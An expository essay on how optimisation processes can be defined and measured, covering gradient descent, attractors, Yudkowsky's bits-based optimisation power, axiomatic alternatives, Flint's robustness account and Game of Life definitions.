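# Characterising optimisation processes and predicting the behaviour of systems that search

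## Basic terms of optimisation, search and prediction

Optimisation, in the broad sense, is any process that pushes part of the world towards outcomes that rank high by some standard. Computer scientists usually use the word more narrowly, to mean finding the input that gives a mathematical function its lowest or highest value. Fitting a line to data is optimisation in both senses. Biological evolution is optimisation only in the broad sense, as is a farmer mending a tractor and later harvesting a large crop of corn. *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, an unfinished essay for readers of the forum LessWrong, includes both of these broader examples. It groups evolution, human action and numerical computation together because each leads to results that chance alone would rarely produce.

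The terms for discussing such processes come from two branches of mathematics: optimisation theory, for comparing outcomes as better or worse, and dynamical systems theory, for describing change over time.

### Objectives and optima

An optimisation problem consists of an objective and a feasible set. The *objective* is the function or ranking by which results count as better or worse, and the *feasible set* contains the options that the problem allows. For a delivery firm, the objective might be the length of the day's route, and the feasible set would be every route that reaches all the customers. Mathematicians tend to write problems so that lower is better. This choice makes no difference, because maximising a function f is the same task as minimising −f, as *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (Weissmann, 2026) points out. The objective doesn't have to be in anyone's mind. *Draft*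 uses a ranking that is an ordering of states, and a person's preference is one special case of it.

A *global minimum* of a function f is a feasible point where f is no higher than at any other feasible point. A *local minimum* is compared only with nearby feasible points. In Weissmann's definition, x* is a local minimum of f if there is some distance ε > 0, however small, such that f(x*) ≤ f(x) for every feasible x closer to x* than ε. When the options are discrete, as with chess positions and gene sequences, a neighbour is a state one permitted step away. A local optimum is then a state that no single permitted step improves, though better states may exist elsewhere.

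A problem can have a local minimum but no global one. *Convex Optimization*, a set of teaching slides by Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, gives the example x³ − 3x. This function has a value of −2 at x = 1 and higher values at all other nearby points. But its value is −18 at x = −3 and falls without limit as x decreases further.

Boyd and colleagues prove that every local minimum of a *convex* problem is also a global minimum. A problem is convex if it involves minimising a convex function over a convex set. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph, and a set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its members. To see why the result holds, suppose x is a local minimum and some distant feasible point y has a lower value. Because the problem is convex, the points on the line from x to y also have lower values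 than x, including points as close to x as one likes, so x cannot be a local minimum. Someone who knows that a problem is convex therefore knows a good deal about where a search will end before running it. Many problems of interest, including training neural networks, are not convex.

### Three kinds of search

*Search* means generating or visiting options and keeping or following those that score better on an objective. People use it when they can't solve a problem analytically, which is usually the case.

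**Gradient descent** works on objectives that vary smoothly. The gradient is the slope of the objective at the current point, or a list of slopes if there are several numbers to adjust. Each step moves against the slope:

new point = old point − step size × gradient

Weissmann shows that a short enough step in this direction always lowers the objective if the gradient is not zero. A longer step can overshoot the region of lower values and increase the objective. In machine learning, the step size is called the learning rate.

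**Selection among random variants** copies the current candidates with random changes, keeps the copies that score better, and repeats. It does not require calculating a slope. Natural selection works roughly like this in populations of living things, with survival and reproduction in place of an explicit score.

**Tree search** suits decisions that come in sequence. A chess program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, and its own replies to those, then scores the positions at the ends of the branches. It works back from these scores, assuming the opponent will always choose the move that is worst for the program. Suppose move A allows replies worth 3 or −5 to the program, and move B allows replies worth 1 or 2. The program values A at −5 and B at 1, so it plays B. The tree grows quickly with depth. If every position has 30 available moves, there are 810,000 possible sequences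 of four moves. Programs therefore stop before the end of the game and estimate the value of the positions they have reached.

### States, attractors and basins

All three kinds of search change something over time, as do rivers and planets. The *state* of a system is its complete configuration at one moment, and its *state space* is the set of all configurations it can be in. A *dynamical system* is a state space and a rule for how the state changes. The Santa Fe Institute's glossary entry describes it as a point moving through the space under an evolution rule. In gradient descent, the state is the current estimate and the rule is the formula above.

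An *attractor* is, loosely, a set of states towards which the system moves from a range of starting points. *On the Concept of Attractor* (Milnor, 1985) compared several exact definitions from the literature and found no agreement on which was the most useful. Milnor's own definition has two conditions. A randomly chosen starting point must have a positive chance of being drawn to the set, and no smaller closed set may draw in the same starting points, ignoring differences of zero total size.

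Milnor deliberately left out stability, the requirement that a system nudged slightly off the attractor should stay nearby. His example was a rule that moves points around a circle, sending the angle θ to θ + 1 − cos θ. Every point except zero moves forwards, and every point converges to zero. Yet a small push forwards from zero sends the state all the way round the circle before it comes back. Milnor counted zero as an attractor, but authors who require stability would not. The disagreement matters here because some accounts of optimisation treat recovery from disturbance as central.

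The *basin of attraction* is the set of starting states from which a system ends up in a given attractor. It is like a river basin, which is all the land that drains into one river. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (Liang and Montúfar, 2025) defines the basin of any point where the gradient is zero as the set of starting points from which gradient descent converges to that point.

### A worked example: the square root of two

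*The ground of optimization*, an essay on what optimising systems have in common, uses the example of finding the square root of two. The objective is (x² − 2)², which is never negative and equals zero exactly when x² = 2. Its gradient is 4x(x² − 2).

The first estimate is 1 and the step size is 0.1. The gradient at 1 is 4 × 1 × (1 − 2) = −4. Subtracting 0.1 × (−4) raises the estimate by 0.4, to 1.4. The next few steps are as follows.

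| Step | Estimate | Gradient there | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0000 | −4.0000 | +0.4000 |
| 1 | 1.4000 | −0.2240 | +0.0224 |
| 2 | 1.4224 | +0.1321 | −0.0132 |
| 3 | 1.4092 | −0.0800 | +0.0080 |
| 4 | 1.4172 | +0.0477 | −0.0048 |
| 5 | 1.4124 | | |

The estimates alternate above and below the square root of two as they approach it. From step 13 onwards, they all round to 1.4142, its value to four decimal places.

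In the terms above, the state space is the number line and the attractor is the single point √2. The basin contains 1 and many other starting points, but not every number, because −√2 also brings the objective to zero and has its own basin.

### Rule, result and path

Someone who asks for a simple description of this process might want the *rule* it follows, the *result* it reaches, or the *path* it takes to that result.

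The rule is very short. Multiplying out the update formula gives

new x = 1.8x − 0.4x³

and that is the entire process. The result has a short description too, "the square root of two", which makes no mention of gradients or steps. The path is the list 1, 1.4, 1.4224, 1.4092 and so on.

The path and the rule can each change without changing the result. The code in *The ground of optimization* also starts from 1, but with a step size of 0.001. Its second estimate is 1.004, and it climbs steadily to the same result without overshooting. It needs about 1,300 steps to bring the gradient below the code's stopping threshold of 0.00000001, compared with about 35 for a step size of 0.1. A different rule can also reach that result. A program that tried random changes to x would keep 1.3, which scores 0.0961 against the starting score of 1, and discard 0.9, which scores 1.4161. Given enough tries,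 it would also end up close to a square root of two.

Close to the answer, the short rule makes the estimates easy to predict. The slope of the gradient at √2 is 16, so each step multiplies the remaining error by roughly 1 − 0.1 × 16 = −0.6. The estimates in the table alternate because this factor is negative, and its size determines how fast they close in. There is no such shortcut further out. Written as a formula in the starting value x, the estimate is a cubic after one step, contains x⁹ after two, and has x to the 59,049th as its highest power after ten, so running the ten steps is far quicker than using the formula.

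The result is in one respect easier to predict than the path. If the estimates settle, they must do so where the gradient is zero, and 4x(x² − 2) = 0 has only three solutions: 0, √2 and −√2. Predicting which one the estimates will reach takes more work. Starting from 2.2 with the same step size of 0.1, they settle at −1.4142, although 1.4142 is much closer. With larger steps, they may not settle at all.

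Liang and Montúfar studied a closely related problem in which the result is much harder to predict from the rule. One of their objectives is (uv − 1)², where u and v are adjustable. Every pair whose product is 1 is a perfect solution, including 1 and 1 or 100 and 0.01. For this family of problems they derived an exact formula for the largest step size at which gradient descent still converges from a given start, apart from a set of exceptions with measure zero. The formula makes it easy to tell whether gradient descent will find a solution, but it can still be hard to tell which one. Arbitrarily close to any starting point on the edge of the region that converges, there are starting points that lead to solutions of every possible size and others that lead to (0, 0), which is not a solution. Measuring such a starting point more precisely therefore does not help to predict where the process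 will end. Liang and Montúfar contrast this with the stable behaviour of gradient descent at smaller step sizes, so the finding does not make gradient descent unpredictable in general. It does show that a two-line rule can have a result that is predictable in outline (the product is 1) even when the particular values of u and v are not.

### Two questions about optimising processes

One question is whether evolution, gradient descent, chess programs and people at work share any simple description beyond the loose one at the start of this section. The other is how well anyone can predict what a searching system will do.

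There are four main accounts of optimisation. The first treats it as unlikely success, measured by how improbable a result at least this good would have been without optimisation. *The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system as a whole physical system that tends to move from many starting states into a small set of states, even when disturbed on the way. A third, more restrictive account applies the term only to systems that search internally, comparing options against an objective that they themselves represent. The fourth counts a system as an optimiser, whatever its inner workings, when describing it as pursuing a goal predicts its behaviour better than the alternative descriptions do.

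Researchers disagree about whether simple laws govern learning and search. Some expect a few simple regularities to explain most of what learning systems do, because much of the detail does not affect the outcome. Others hold that no simple general description exists, because what a search finds depends on details of the problem and the system that no short law can capture.

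## Optimisation as an unlikely success, measured in bits

Under the first account, we judge optimisation by its results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality, set it out in 2008 in the essay *Optimization*, then at greater length in *Measuring Optimization Power*.

To calculate how unlikely a success was, rank every possible outcome from worst to best. Find the probability of getting an outcome at least as good as the one that occurred if no optimisation had taken place. Then take the logarithm of that probability to base 2 and reverse its sign:

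optimisation power = −log₂ (baseline probability of an outcome at least this good)

Optimisation is measured in bits, and each extra bit halves the baseline probability of doing at least as well. Suppose there are eight outcomes, all equally likely under the baseline distribution. Two of the eight are at least as good as the second best, so the probability of doing at least that well is 1/4, and the second-best outcome scores 2 bits. The best outcome scores 3 bits and the worst scores 0. A one-in-a-million result scores about 20 bits.

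Outcomes that rank equally get the same score. *Draft* ranks three coin flips by the number of heads. Three heads score 3 bits, but two heads score 1, because half of the possible sequences contain two or more. *Draft* also defines the optimisation between two states as the difference in their scores, so going from two heads to three is worth 2 bits and going back is worth −2.

### The case for judging by results

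The measure requires only an ordering of outcomes and a baseline. It doesn't require knowing how a process works, so it applies to both natural selection and engineers.

Yudkowsky's main example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the ways of arranging those atoms would make a vehicle, and most of the vehicles among them would be worse for the driver than a Corolla. Faster and safer cars are possible, so the Corolla is not optimal, but its designers still had to find a very rare arrangement. Natural selection also finds such arrangements, including the rabbit, whose score is enormous whatever process produced it. Creationists argue that shaking a box of atoms would never produce a rabbit. Yudkowsky agrees, but writes that they overlook natural selection, which accumulates complexity over billions of years.

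Yudkowsky also treats a high score as evidence that an optimiser was at work. A commenter on his essay pointed out that this depends on how high an optimiser would have scored. If any optimiser in the situation would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

The ordering can also cause trouble, because someone might choose it after seeing the outcome. Any sequence of 30 coin flips scores 30 bits under a ranking that puts that sequence alone at the top. Yudkowsky answers that describing a process by its goal should shorten the description of what happens by more bits than it takes to state the goal. Stating a particular sequence of 30 flips takes 30 bits, so the full description gets no shorter. Sometimes no ordering exists. In evolution, gene variant A can displace B, B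 can displace C, and C can displace A. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can interpret a population going round such a cycle as optimising.

### Keeping the best of n random draws

One of the simplest searches is to draw n options at random from the baseline and keep the best. If ties never happen, its expected score has an exact formula.

For a single draw, let U be the baseline probability of doing at least as well. U is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, since a draw has a 10% chance of landing in the top 10%, and so on. Using natural logarithms, the score is −ln U, in units called nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). This quantity varies in the same way as the waiting time for a random event that happens once a minute on average. Keeping the best of n draws means keeping the highest of n scores, which is like waiting for the last of n such events. The first to happen takes 1/n of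 a minute on average, the next takes a further 1/(n − 1), and the last takes a full minute once it is the only one left. The expected score is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n nats

which is the nth harmonic number. For n = 1,024, it is about 7.51 nats, or 10.83 bits.

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* is another way to compare a search with its baseline. It takes the ratio of each outcome's new probability to its old one and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the results the search produces. Suppose an outcome is a fraction v of the way up the ranking. Keeping the best of n draws makes it n × vⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. The average of ln v over the results is −1/n, so the divergence is

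ln n − (n − 1)/n nats

For n = 1,024, this is about 5.93 nats, or 8.56 bits.

A process that picks at random from exactly the top 1/1,024 of the ranking has a divergence of 10 bits, which is a useful baseline for both figures. Keeping the best of 1,024 draws is less precise, since the best draw falls outside the top 1/1,024 in about 37% of runs. This spread lowers the divergence by 1.44 bits. The expected score is 0.83 bits above 10 because it is an average of logarithms, and very lucky runs raise it by more than unlucky ones lower it.

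The two quantities also measure different things. A single random draw involves no selection, so its divergence is zero. Its expected score is still 1.44 bits, because the draw lands somewhere in the ranking and scores for whatever ranks below it. The divergence does not depend on the ranking. A process that kept the worst of 1,024 draws would also have a divergence of 8.56 bits, but its expected score would be only about 0.001 bits.

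### The search for a theory like Shannon's

"Information" was a vague word until Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication gave it a measure that works for any kind of message. Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel looked for a similar measure of optimisation in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023).

They wanted the measure to reflect how much better one outcome is than another, which a ranking leaves out. Coming second out of three should count for more if second place is almost as good as first than if it is barely better than last. *How to measure optimisation power*, a LessWrong discussion from 2012, raised a similar worry about solutions that are far harder to find but only slightly better. Best-of-n search produces such solutions when the options' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The best of 10 draws then has an average quality of 0.91 and scores 4.2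 bits, while the best of 1,024 has an average quality of 0.999 and scores 10.8 bits. One participant in the discussion thought this was a merit of the measure, because it correctly shows that the problem leaves little room for improvement.

A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the sizes of the gaps between those numbers are meaningful. But utilities have no natural zero or unit, just as temperatures can be in Celsius or Fahrenheit, so a good measure should not depend on the choice of scale. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel first tried subtracting the worst outcome's utility from every utility, but this makes the score depend on outcomes that cannot happen. If three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the best one scores 0.81 bits. Adding a fourth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of occurring raises that score to 1.58 bits. They write that such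 an addition can make the score arbitrarily low, but under their definition the score instead approaches Yudkowsky's original score. They also considered John Wentworth's result connecting utility with description length, but found that its bits were just units of utility.

They then wrote down six formal conditions. A measure that compares an action with the baseline should:

- vary continuously with the probabilities and utilities;
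- stay the same if someone multiplies every utility by the same positive number;
- stay the same if someone adds the same number to every utility;
- be zero if the action leaves expected utility (the average, weighted by probability) unchanged;
- be higher for actions with higher expected utility;
- average across mixtures, so that tossing a fair coin to choose between two actions scores halfway between them.

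They also hoped for something more interesting than expected utility itself. They proved, however, that every measure meeting the six conditions has the form

score = c × (expected utility with the action − expected utility under the baseline)

where c is a positive number that sets the unit.

The proof starts from the averaging condition, which implies that the score is an average of numbers assigned to individual outcomes. Because the score must rise with expected utility, ranking gambles by the average of these numbers gives the same order as ranking them by expected utility. By a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, two sets of numbers that give the same ranking of all gambles can differ only in their zero and their unit. The score must be zero when nothing changes, which fixes the zero at the baseline's expected utility.

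This leaves some freedom, because c can depend on the baseline and the utilities. For example, a commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested measuring how many standard deviations an action raises expected utility above the baseline. This measure has the required form whenever utilities vary under the baseline, and it could be useful, but it is still expected utility on a new scale. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call their theorem moderately strong evidence that no interesting measure can meet the six conditions.

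The conditions are open to dispute. One reader compared getting a menial job with robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it. If the job pays more, the conditions require it to score higher, even though the robbery may be harder to do.

Yudkowsky's measure meets the averaging condition and the two conditions about scale, but fails the other three. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel demonstrated one of these failures using three equally likely outcomes with utilities of 0, 3 and 4. The table also includes the scores for doing nothing and the scores from an alternative measure by Scott Garrabrant.

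| Option | Expected utility | Yudkowsky's score (bits) | Garrabrant's score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2.33 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Get 3 for certain | 3 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Even chance of 0 or 4 | 2 | 0.79 | −0.02 |

The gamble has a lower expected utility than the certain 3 but scores more bits on average. It scores 0 bits half the time and log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, the other half, which averages 0.79. The certain 3 always scores −log₂ (2/3), or 0.58 bits, which is less than doing nothing scores.

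Garrabrant's proposal drops the averaging condition. It defines disturbance as how much an action changes the probabilities of outcomes, regardless of anyone's goals, and measures it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this time averaging over the baseline's outcomes. The amount of optimisation is the *least* disturbance that would have raised expected utility by as much as the action did, and any further disturbance is wasted. In the example, the least disturbing way to reach an expected utility of 3 is to change the probabilities of 0, 3 and 4 from 1/3 each to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, which is a disturbance of 0.14 bits. If an action lowers expected utility, the score is minus the least disturbance that would restore it.

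This measure puts all three options in the right order and meets the other five conditions. But it scores only whole probability distributions, so it can't be used to measure how much optimisation a single outcome represents. It also gives an infinite score for guaranteeing the 4, whereas Yudkowsky's measure gives 1.58 bits. The score is infinite because any distribution that does as well must rule out the 0 and the 3, and this form of the divergence is infinite when an action makes a possible outcome impossible.

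In *Draft*, Alex Altair thinks the whole project asks for too much. In his view, optimisation is a system's state moving up an ordering, and how much better one state is than another doesn't matter. An agent needs utilities to choose between, say, a 70% chance of a good result and a 60% chance of a better one, but gradient descent and natural selection never face that choice. Altair also works only with deterministic systems, in which each starting state leads to one path, so there are no gambles to compare. This is a good defence of the measure for a rock rolling into a crater, but it is less help to someone who wants to compare actions with uncertain results, for whom the table's middle row shows a real defect.

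### Where the baseline comes from

All of these measures need a baseline, and there is no general rule for choosing one. *Draft* describes a rocket that carries samples from another planet back to Earth. The baseline could give equal probability to every location in a region of space containing both planets, to every outcome that releases the energy in the fuel, or to every orbit with that energy that passes through the launch site. The more knowledge the baseline includes, the less surprising the landing is and the fewer bits it scores. Altair accepts this and says the choice depends on what one wants to compare the outcome with.

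Treating all outcomes as equally likely does not avoid the problem. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined a list containing one outcome in which the laws of physics hold and a vast number in which they break. If every outcome has equal weight and the lawful one ranks highest, then anything that happens counts as a very large amount of optimisation.

Garrett Baker objected in the same discussion that a measure based on surprise would make optimisation disappear as knowledge increased. Someone who wrote a search program and knows where it will end up is not surprised by the result, but the program is still searching. Someone replied with the example of a robot whose builder gives a room a 1/2,048 probability of being tidy without the robot. If the robot tidies the room, it scores 11 bits. Knowing exactly how the robot works doesn't lower the score, because the probability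 is for a room without the robot. Being more confident that the room would have stayed untidy raises it. They added that an experiment could replace the imagined room, by setting up the same mess twice and putting the robot in only once.

Abram Demski's criticism is harder to answer. Someone who knows that a room has a tidying robot in it already expects the room to be tidy. To get the 11 bits, they have to forget the robot while keeping everything else they know, so they must first have identified the robot as the thing to forget. Demski suspects that any general procedure for doing this would need a built-in way of detecting agents. On this view, the measure can confirm that something is an optimiser only after it has been picked out by some other means.

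Altair replied that people do this sort of subtraction all the time. To judge how competent a friend is, he imagines what a typical person would have done in the same situation. He also suggested using the average over every path the system could have taken as a baseline, which doesn't require removing anything. The optimiser's own path would be included but would make little difference among so many others. Demski doubted that there is a satisfying mathematical version of the subtraction, and Altair conceded that averaging over paths requires deciding how to weight each one.

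A score for evolution depends heavily on what its author assumes would have happened without natural selection, because nobody can rerun the history of life to check. The assumption matters less for a robot in a room, because we can take the robot out and see what happens.

### Easy successes and costly searches

Another critic in the 2023 discussion described two buttons, one that creates the best possible world and one that dispenses a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the scores differ vastly if the baseline covers all possible worlds. The critic concluded that the measure may reflect a person's surroundings more than their abilities, since getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert.

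A baseline can account for the surroundings. If the baseline is pressing a button at random, the best possible world scores 1 bit and the taco scores 0. The critic anticipated this reply, but argued that working out how likely a taco is in each place amounts to working out how hard it is to get, which the measure was supposed to reveal. Altair responded that optimisation belongs to a whole system, including its buttons. Someone interested in the person's contribution can then ask what that person would achieve in other environments.

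The measure also ignores how much work a search takes. A participant in the 2012 discussion complained that exhaustive search, which checks every option, would get the highest possible score. Others replied that this is true only if the system has enough time to finish. A machine that is smashed after a year, before it finishes checking, achieves nothing and scores zero. This gives a score to a particular machine with a particular deadline, but not to an algorithm in general. Another participant pointed out that finding a number that makes a sum come out right is trivial, while finding values that make a complicated logical formula true can be extremely hard. Yet the two problems could be set up so that a random guess had the same chance of solving either, and a correct answer would then score the same in both.

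Yudkowsky had already distinguished optimisation power from intelligence, which he described as *efficient* optimisation. He suggested dividing the power of a system by the resources it uses. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, developed a measure with a similar aim for living things:

K = log₁₀ (expected cost of blind search ÷ expected cost of the organism's search)

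Each extra unit of K means the organism reaches its goal with a tenth of the effort, relative to blind search. K is closely related to Yudkowsky's measure. If a result has a baseline probability of p, blind search takes 1/p attempts on average to match it. When every attempt takes the same effort, the logarithm of blind search's effort is therefore Yudkowsky's score, apart from the choice of base, and K subtracts the logarithm of the organism's effort. A search that only draws at random has a K of zero, however good its eventual result.

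Chis-Ciure and Levin's first example is an amoeba crawling 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length, towards a chemical signal. They estimate that random wandering would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds to cover the distance. The amoeba takes about 100 seconds, so K is around 2.2. Another common formula for the random walk would halve the blind search time, which would lower K by only 0.3.

Their second example depends far more on the choice of baseline. Over 37 days, planarian flatworms in a solution of barium chloride lose their heads and grow new ones that can tolerate it. About 2,700 gene transcripts change their activity in the new heads, and Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires a coordinated change in ten of them. There are roughly 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten from 2,700. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, testing them all would take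 about 1.9 × 10²⁰ years. This gives a K of about 21.

They describe this as a minimum, because it leaves out many of the ways in which a worm's cells can vary. But the figure of ten genes is an assumption, and if only five changed, the same arithmetic would reduce K to about 8.6. The calculation also assumes that only one combination works and that the blind search goes through all of them. If a million worked, K would fall by about 6. Chis-Ciure and Levin warn that K is "only as good as the null model", their term for the blind search, but argue that researchers who use the measure must at least state their assumptions. The amoeba's score is much more secure, because its baseline comes from measurements of how amoebas wander.

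### Optimisation power as an assumption

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) treats optimisation power as an input instead of calculating it from results. It defines an optimiser as a rule that takes a baseline distribution, a target function and a power k, and returns a new distribution. At k = 0, the new distribution is the same as the baseline. As k rises, the expected value of the target never falls, and in the limit almost all the probability is on outcomes where the target is close to its highest value. The paper uses this definition to study what happens when a powerful AI system pursues values slightly different from those of its designers.

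One of their examples multiplies the baseline probability of each outcome x by e^(k × target value of x), then rescales the results to sum to 1. For three equally likely outcomes with values of 0, 3 and 4, setting k to 1 gives probabilities of about 1%, 27% and 72%. Doubling all the values has the same effect as doubling k, so k is only meaningful relative to the scale of the target. Another rule that fits their definition selects a best outcome for any k above zero. The same k can therefore correspond to very different amounts of optimisation, so it can't be used to measure optimisation, though this doesn't matter when studying the limit. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses a comparable parameter called optimisation pressure. Reducing it keeps an agent's behaviour closer to that of an agent with no information about its goal.

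Measuring power without a baseline can leave many situations impossible to compare. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), on people losing control to an AI adviser, compares ways of measuring how much power a person has. It requires a measure to work without prior probabilities and to count steering but not luck, so a person who is rewarded whatever they do should score zero for control. Yudkowsky's measure would fail both tests, since it needs a baseline and gives a lucky draw the same score as a skilled choice. The paper finds that ranking situations by dominance alone meets its requirements as far as a ranking can. But this leaves many pairs of situations unranked, so it cannot provide a single number.

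## Optimisation as a physical tendency towards a small set of states

Optimisation power depends on the choice of a baseline. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) proposes a definition that doesn't need one, because it doesn't separate the optimiser from everything else. It defines an optimising system as a whole physical system that tends to move from any state in a broad basin of attraction into a much smaller target set, even if something disturbs it on the way.

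Flint imagines sealing a team of builders in a chamber with food, lighting, materials and a blueprint. Left alone, they will build the house. If someone removes a few walls, the builders will replace them. The basin is every arrangement of living builders and usable materials, and the target set is every arrangement in which the materials form the house in the blueprint. If someone scrambles the atoms so thoroughly that no builders remain, the system has left its basin, which Flint describes as the death of an optimising system.

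On this account, optimisation depends on whether a system recovers from disturbances, not on how improbable its final state is. A dart that hits the bullseye by luck has reached an improbable state, but a gust of wind would have sent it elsewhere and nothing would have brought it back.

### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint compares optimising systems in three ways. *Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. *Duality* is how clearly we can divide the system into an engine that optimises and an object it works on. *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change can change the system's target set while leaving it an optimising system.

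A ball in a valley is a simple case. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, and a push on the way down only delays it. If it were turned into a cube, it would no longer roll to the bottom. No distinct part of the system does the optimising, and no microscopic change would make the ball roll somewhere else.

Adding a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom lets the system tolerate many disturbances that would defeat gravity alone. If someone builds a fence across the slope, for example, the robot can lift the ball over it. Flint treats this as a difference of degree, with the lone ball as a weak optimising system and the ball with its robot as a stronger one. But the robot also brings new weaknesses. A single wrong bit in its memory might disable it, whereas hardly any microscopic change could stop a lone ball from rolling. Another wrong bit might reverse the sign of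 a calculation, so that the robot carries the ball to the highest point instead. The system with the robot scores high on duality and retargetability. Its robustness is harder to state as one number, because it has gained some tolerances and lost others, and Flint gives no rule for weighing them.

A tree tends to grow to its full size, and its target set contains every full-grown shape it could take. Cutting off a branch changes which of these shapes it reaches. Flint points out that a felled tree can even grow a new trunk, which no machine can match. Yet he finds no engine of optimisation inside the tree. Natural selection produced the tree but does not drive its growth. DNA is a better candidate, but it can do nothing without the rest of the cell. Damaging the DNA in a few cells also makes little difference to the tree, so giving a grown tree leaves of a different shape would mean changing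 the DNA in all its cells at once. That makes a grown tree hard to retarget, whereas a change to the single fertilised cell from which a tree grows would pass into every later cell.

Flint's two main examples of systems that do not optimise are billiard balls on a table and a satellite in orbit. If someone moves one ball while the others are rolling, they all come to rest in different places than they otherwise would have. If someone nudges the satellite, it enters a new orbit and stays there.

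Both verdicts depend on the choice of target set. If the target set is "all the balls are at rest", it is a tiny part of a state space that includes speeds as well as positions, and friction will bring the balls to rest wherever anyone moves them. A satellite in a low orbit loses height through air resistance, so it also tends towards a small set of states, in which it has fallen to Earth. Flint is right about the targets he had in mind, a particular arrangement of balls and a particular orbit. But his essay is inconsistent about the satellite, because it later gives an orbit as an example of a cycle into which a system stably settles. A satellite that never returns to its orbit after a nudge is not in such a cycle.

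### The limits of the square-root program

The program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent is Flint's clearest example because anyone can run it. He writes that the first estimate can be any number and that overwriting the estimate while the program is running does not change the final answer, though both claims are true only within limits.

With Flint's step size of 0.001, each step multiplies the estimate x by 1.008 − 0.004x². If x is above about 22.4 or below about −22.4, this factor is below −1, so each new estimate has the opposite sign and a larger magnitude than the last, until the numbers are too big for the computer to store. Starting from a negative number usually leads to the negative root, as −10 does, but −18 overshoots zero and leads to the positive root. At 0 the gradient is 0, so the program stops at once and returns 0.

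The table shows what happens when someone overwrites an estimate that was approaching √2. Overwriting the estimate has the same effect as restarting from the new value, since the program keeps no other record of its progress. A step size of 0.1 makes the basin narrow enough for the estimate to leave by accident.

| New value | Next three estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.400, 0.694, 1.116 | √2 |
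| 2.5 | −1.750, −1.006, −1.404 | −√2 |
| 2.6 | −2.350, 0.963, 1.376 | √2 |
| 3 | −5.4, 53.3, about −60,000 | diverges |

The program recovers from a disturbance of 2 but not from one of 2.5, which leads to the wrong root. It recovers from a larger disturbance of 2.6 because the estimate changes sign twice. The basin of √2 is therefore not a single interval, and no threshold size of disturbance separates recovery from failure. Flint's robustness scale, which includes the size of the disturbances a system can absorb, is too simple even for this program.

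The result at 2.5 is a failure only if the target set is √2 alone. If the target set contains both roots, the program has recovered, and the basin includes almost every estimate between −2.65 and 2.65, except zero and the isolated values that land exactly on it. The program is the same under both descriptions of its target.

For this program, the outer edge of the basin is at √(2 + 1/(2 × step size)). Smaller steps widen the basin, but no fixed step size makes it cover the whole number line. This is consistent with the definition, since Flint says elsewhere in the essay that every basin has a finite extent. But we learn little from calling something an optimising system until we know where its basin ends, and finding the edge can take some work even for a one-line rule.

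### Exact definitions in the Game of Life

John Conway's Game of Life is an endless grid of square cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The rules don't mark where an object ends and its surroundings begin. In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021), Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar used this setting to define robustness and retargetability precisely.

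- A *pattern* is any state of the grid. The candidate for being an optimising system is a pattern with finitely many live cells.
- A *context* is a pattern that supplies the surroundings. Placing the candidate in a context means overwriting the cells it occupies and a border one cell wide.
- A *property* is a set of patterns, and it serves as the target set.
- A candidate is *robust* for a property within a set of contexts if, whichever of those contexts it starts in, the grid eventually reaches a state with that property.

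The basin of attraction is the largest set of contexts for which this holds. A candidate seems more like an optimising system the larger its set of contexts and the narrower its property.

Their main example is the *eater*, a small stable pattern that destroys certain patterns that run into it and then regains its shape. Suppose the context contains only *gliders*, five-cell patterns that move diagonally across the grid, all heading for the eater. The grid ends up empty except for the eater, much as a ball ends up at the bottom of its valley. A glider is more like the satellite, because it does not return to its old course if a collision redirects it.

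Krakovna and Kumar include any disturbance, such as a glider that will hit the candidate at step 500, in the context from the start rather than changing the grid partway through. The same rules then govern the disturbance and everything else. In a discussion of their essay, they accept that some outside interventions probably can't be represented this way.

A candidate is *retargetable* for a set of properties if, within a single set of contexts, a small change to the candidate can make it robust for any of those properties. A *glider gun* is a pattern that sends out a stream of gliders. Rotating the gun makes it fire into a different quarter of the grid, so it is retargetable for the four properties "there is a glider in this quarter" within, for example, the set of contexts that contain only unchanging patterns out of its way. Rotation alters many cells but is easy to describe, so whether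 it is a small change depends on how we measure size. Krakovna and Kumar list several possible measures for changes and for properties, but find none clearly correct.

They also mistakenly counted the empty grid as an optimising system at first, because small groups of live cells often die out and leave it empty again. They then realised that the same can happen in the empty area around *any* finite pattern without affecting the pattern, so by this standard every finite pattern would be an optimising system. A commenter gave the similar example of two distant planets falling towards each other. The planets will collide whatever people do on Earth, so the universe reliably reaches that outcome from a wide range of starting states on Earth. The definition lacks a way to exclude disturbances that have nothing to do with the target.

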